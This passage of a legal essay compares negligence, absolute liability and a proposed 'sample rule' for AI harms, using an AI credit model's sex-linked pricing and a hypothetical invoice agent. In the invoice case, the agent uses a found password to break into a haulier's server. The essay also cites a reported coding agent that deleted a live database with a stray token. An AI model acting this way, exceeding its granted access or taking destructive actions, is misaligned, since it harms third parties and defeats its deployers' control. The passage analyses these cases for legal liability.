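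A matched borrower can also help a claimant under ECOA. In *Latimore v. Citibank Federal Savings Bank* (Posner, 1998), Helen Latimore, a Black homeowner in Chicago, had asked Citibank to lend her $51,000. The bank would lend no more than 75% of a home's value, and its appraiser valued hers at $45,000, though an earlier appraisal had put it at $82,000. Latimore lost, partly because she could not show that the bank had treated a white borrower in her position any better. Judge Posner pointed out that borrowers seldom compete for one loan the way employees compete for one promotion, so credit cases usually lack a comparator.

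But he also imagined a white applicant, Eromital, who was as creditworthy as Latimore and applied to the same office for a similar loan, secured by a house appraised at the same amount. If the bank had approved him and rejected her, it would have had "a duty of explaining" the difference. The woman with the 9% loan has found a comparable applicant of this kind. But under ECOA the bank would probably only have to produce a reason, and she would then have to prove that it was a cover for discrimination. The sample rule requires the bank to convince the court that its reason is true and fits the list.

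In its defence, the bank reruns the model on her application with a two-year career break removed and nothing else changed, and the quote falls to 7%. The break therefore accounts for the whole difference. More women than men take such breaks, so the bank must also prove that charging more for them is a proportionate way to predict repayment.

Suppose the bank's records show that 4 in 100 women with career breaks default, and so do 4 in 100 women with the same finances and no break. The figures for men are the same. The defence fails because a career break does not predict default. If 6 in 100 borrowers with breaks defaulted, the bank would still have to prove that two extra percentage points of interest were in proportion to its extra losses.

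At this step, the case no longer resembles an equal pay claim. A seniority system excuses unequal pay even if long service makes nobody better at the job, because the Act does not require seniority to predict anything. But a loan's price is partly a prediction, and the court has to judge whether that prediction is sound.

The bank would probably win under ECOA if courts accept the current federal interpretation. The regulations that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes under ECOA allowed disparate impact claims until the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed them. A lender that uses a neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Nobody at the bank intended that. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows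 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date and notes that courts may not agree with the change. The CFPB notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so she could bring one under that Act if the loan were a mortgage.

Some opponents of the change cited the Equal Pay Act, which also forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex. The CFPB replied that the Act has "a very different statutory structure", because it specifies exactly what counts as discrimination, namely lower pay for equal work unless an exception applies. The sample rule would add that kind of specific definition to credit law. The agency also warned that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that make credit available to more people. The same objection could be made to the sample rule, although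 a lender that can show its prices track repayment would face little risk of liability.

Lost records would hurt the bank more than they hurt Citibank. Federal rules required Citibank to keep its appraiser's notes for 25 months, but it lost them when a branch closed. Courts normally presume that a record lost in breach of such a rule was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Posner did not apply that presumption because the loss was accidental. Under the sample rule, a bank that had accidentally deleted the old version of its model would probably be unable to prove its defence, and would lose for that reason alone.

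The woman recovers her $2,000 and pays 7% from then on. She receives another $2,000 unless the bank proves it had reasonable grounds for its confidence, perhaps because it compared matched men and women before launch and found no gap. If she proves that the bank's staff reported the gap and managers kept the model anyway, her award rises to $6,000.

ECOA already has a remedy that depends partly on fault. Counsel Stack's *Civil liability* sets out a borrower's right to actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. One factor in the punitive amount is how far the violation was intentional. A woman who could prove deliberate discrimination might therefore receive $12,000, twice the most she could get under the sample rule. LegalFix's *§ 1691e. Civil liability* reproduces the provision for class actions, which limits punitive damages to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever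 is less, so ten thousand overcharged women would each receive at most $50 in punitive damages.

### The break-in

Suppose a wholesaler tells its AI agent to match a month's invoices with those of a haulage company. One invoice is missing. The agent finds a haulage employee's password in an old email, logs in to the haulier's server and downloads the invoice along with a customer list. Investigating the incident and closing its booking system for a day cost the haulier $80,000.

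*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS had deployed the agent itself, whereas the haulier had nothing to do with the wholesaler's agent.

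The haulier must prove that the agent entered its server without permission. The haulier's log shows a login from the wholesaler's network at two in the morning, using the password of an employee who had never agreed to this use. The wholesaler's records should confirm that the agent made the login. If the wholesaler has deleted them, the court presumes that the agent did. *Acting with AI* supports this kind of rule, arguing that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

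The server case stops resembling an equal pay claim here, at the first step, because the haulier needs no comparator.

The wholesaler argues that the developer should have trained the agent to stop at a login page, but that is not a listed defence. The two companies have a contract about the agent, so the developer does not count as an outsider. The wholesaler could escape liability only if an unannounced update had caused the break-in. For example, if the developer had released a new version without notice the previous evening, and only that version used the password in trials, the wholesaler would have a good defence and the haulier could collect from the developer.

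If there was no update, the wholesaler pays and can sue the developer for a share. The developer replies that the wholesaler gave the agent access to every employee's email and switched off a setting that makes it ask before using a password. In an ordinary tort case, both companies might partly succeed by blaming each other. The reason, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues, is that tort law on AI relies on how much the user controlled the output and what the developer could foresee, and autonomous agents weaken both.

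The wholesaler's settings would not always count against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's failure to step in does not excuse a developer whose design hides from users what an agent's sub-agents do. If the wholesaler's screen showed only "matching invoices" while a sub-agent was logging in, the developer should bear a larger share. The setting is stronger evidence in the developer's favour, because the wholesaler chose to switch it off.

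The haulier can ignore this argument. The wholesaler must pay it $80,000 for its loss and another $80,000 because, having switched off the password check, the wholesaler could hardly prove it had reasonable grounds for believing that its agent would not misuse a password. If the court finds the developer 40% responsible, the wholesaler recovers $32,000 from the developer, which reduces its own share to $128,000. If the wholesaler had ignored an earlier break-in by the same agent, it would owe the haulier $240,000.

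### The same cases under negligence and absolute liability

Negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial losses, so both claimants might lose under the ordinary rules. To make the comparison fair, suppose a statute requires deployers to take reasonable care to avoid both harms.

The borrower would then have to prove that a careful bank would have found the gap. If the bank had hired a competent auditor who missed it, she would probably lose. The gap between the two interest rates would be the same as before, but most of the trial would be about the audit.

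The haulier has a better chance. The wholesaler might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular login, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, and that a defendant need not foresee exactly how it happens. It cites Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workmen had left unattended. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion that caused them was not. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

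The haulier would still lose if the wholesaler had used every sensible safeguard and the agent had got past them. Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

A jury might also reduce the haulier's compensation because it left an old password active. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examines what happens when jurors first blame an AI system and then have to reassign its share of the blame to people or companies. In one example, the victim is 10% at fault and the AI system 15%. A victim with an $80,000 loss could recover $72,000 if the other parties absorbed the system's share, but only $60,000 if the victim absorbed it.

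Absolute liability makes both claims simple. The borrower proves the rates and the match, the haulier proves the break-in, and neither defendant can offer an explanation. This is harsh on a defendant with a good explanation. Suppose the man pays 7% because he accepted a two-point discount for automatic payments. The bank offers the discount to everyone, and women use it as often as men, but the woman declined it. The bank would win under the sample rule and lose under absolute liability.

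| Facts | Negligence | Sample rule | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A career break explains the rate but does not predict repayment; a competent audit missed the gap | Bank wins with the audit | Borrower wins with the matched records | Borrower wins with the matched records |
| A discount open to everyone explains the rate | Bank wins, since it was not careless | Bank wins with the discount records | Borrower wins with the matched records |
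| Nobody can explain the rate | Borrower wins only if she proves that a careful bank would have found the gap | Borrower wins because the bank cannot prove a defence | Borrower wins with the matched records |
| The wholesaler switched off the password check | Haulier probably wins with the settings and reports of earlier incidents | Haulier wins with the server logs | Haulier wins with the server logs |
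| The wholesaler used every sensible safeguard | Wholesaler wins with evidence of its precautions | Haulier wins with the server logs | Haulier wins with the server logs |
| An unannounced update caused the break-in | Wholesaler wins; haulier must prove that the developer was careless | Haulier wins against the developer after the wholesaler proves the update | Haulier wins against the wholesaler |

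The sample rule has a weakness in the update case. If the developer has since gone bankrupt, the haulier receives little or nothing, even though the wholesaler chose to use the agent and can afford to pay. A legislature could allow the update defence only where the developer has the money or insurance to cover the claim. Wholesalers would then have a reason to check a developer's insurance before giving its agent access to their email.
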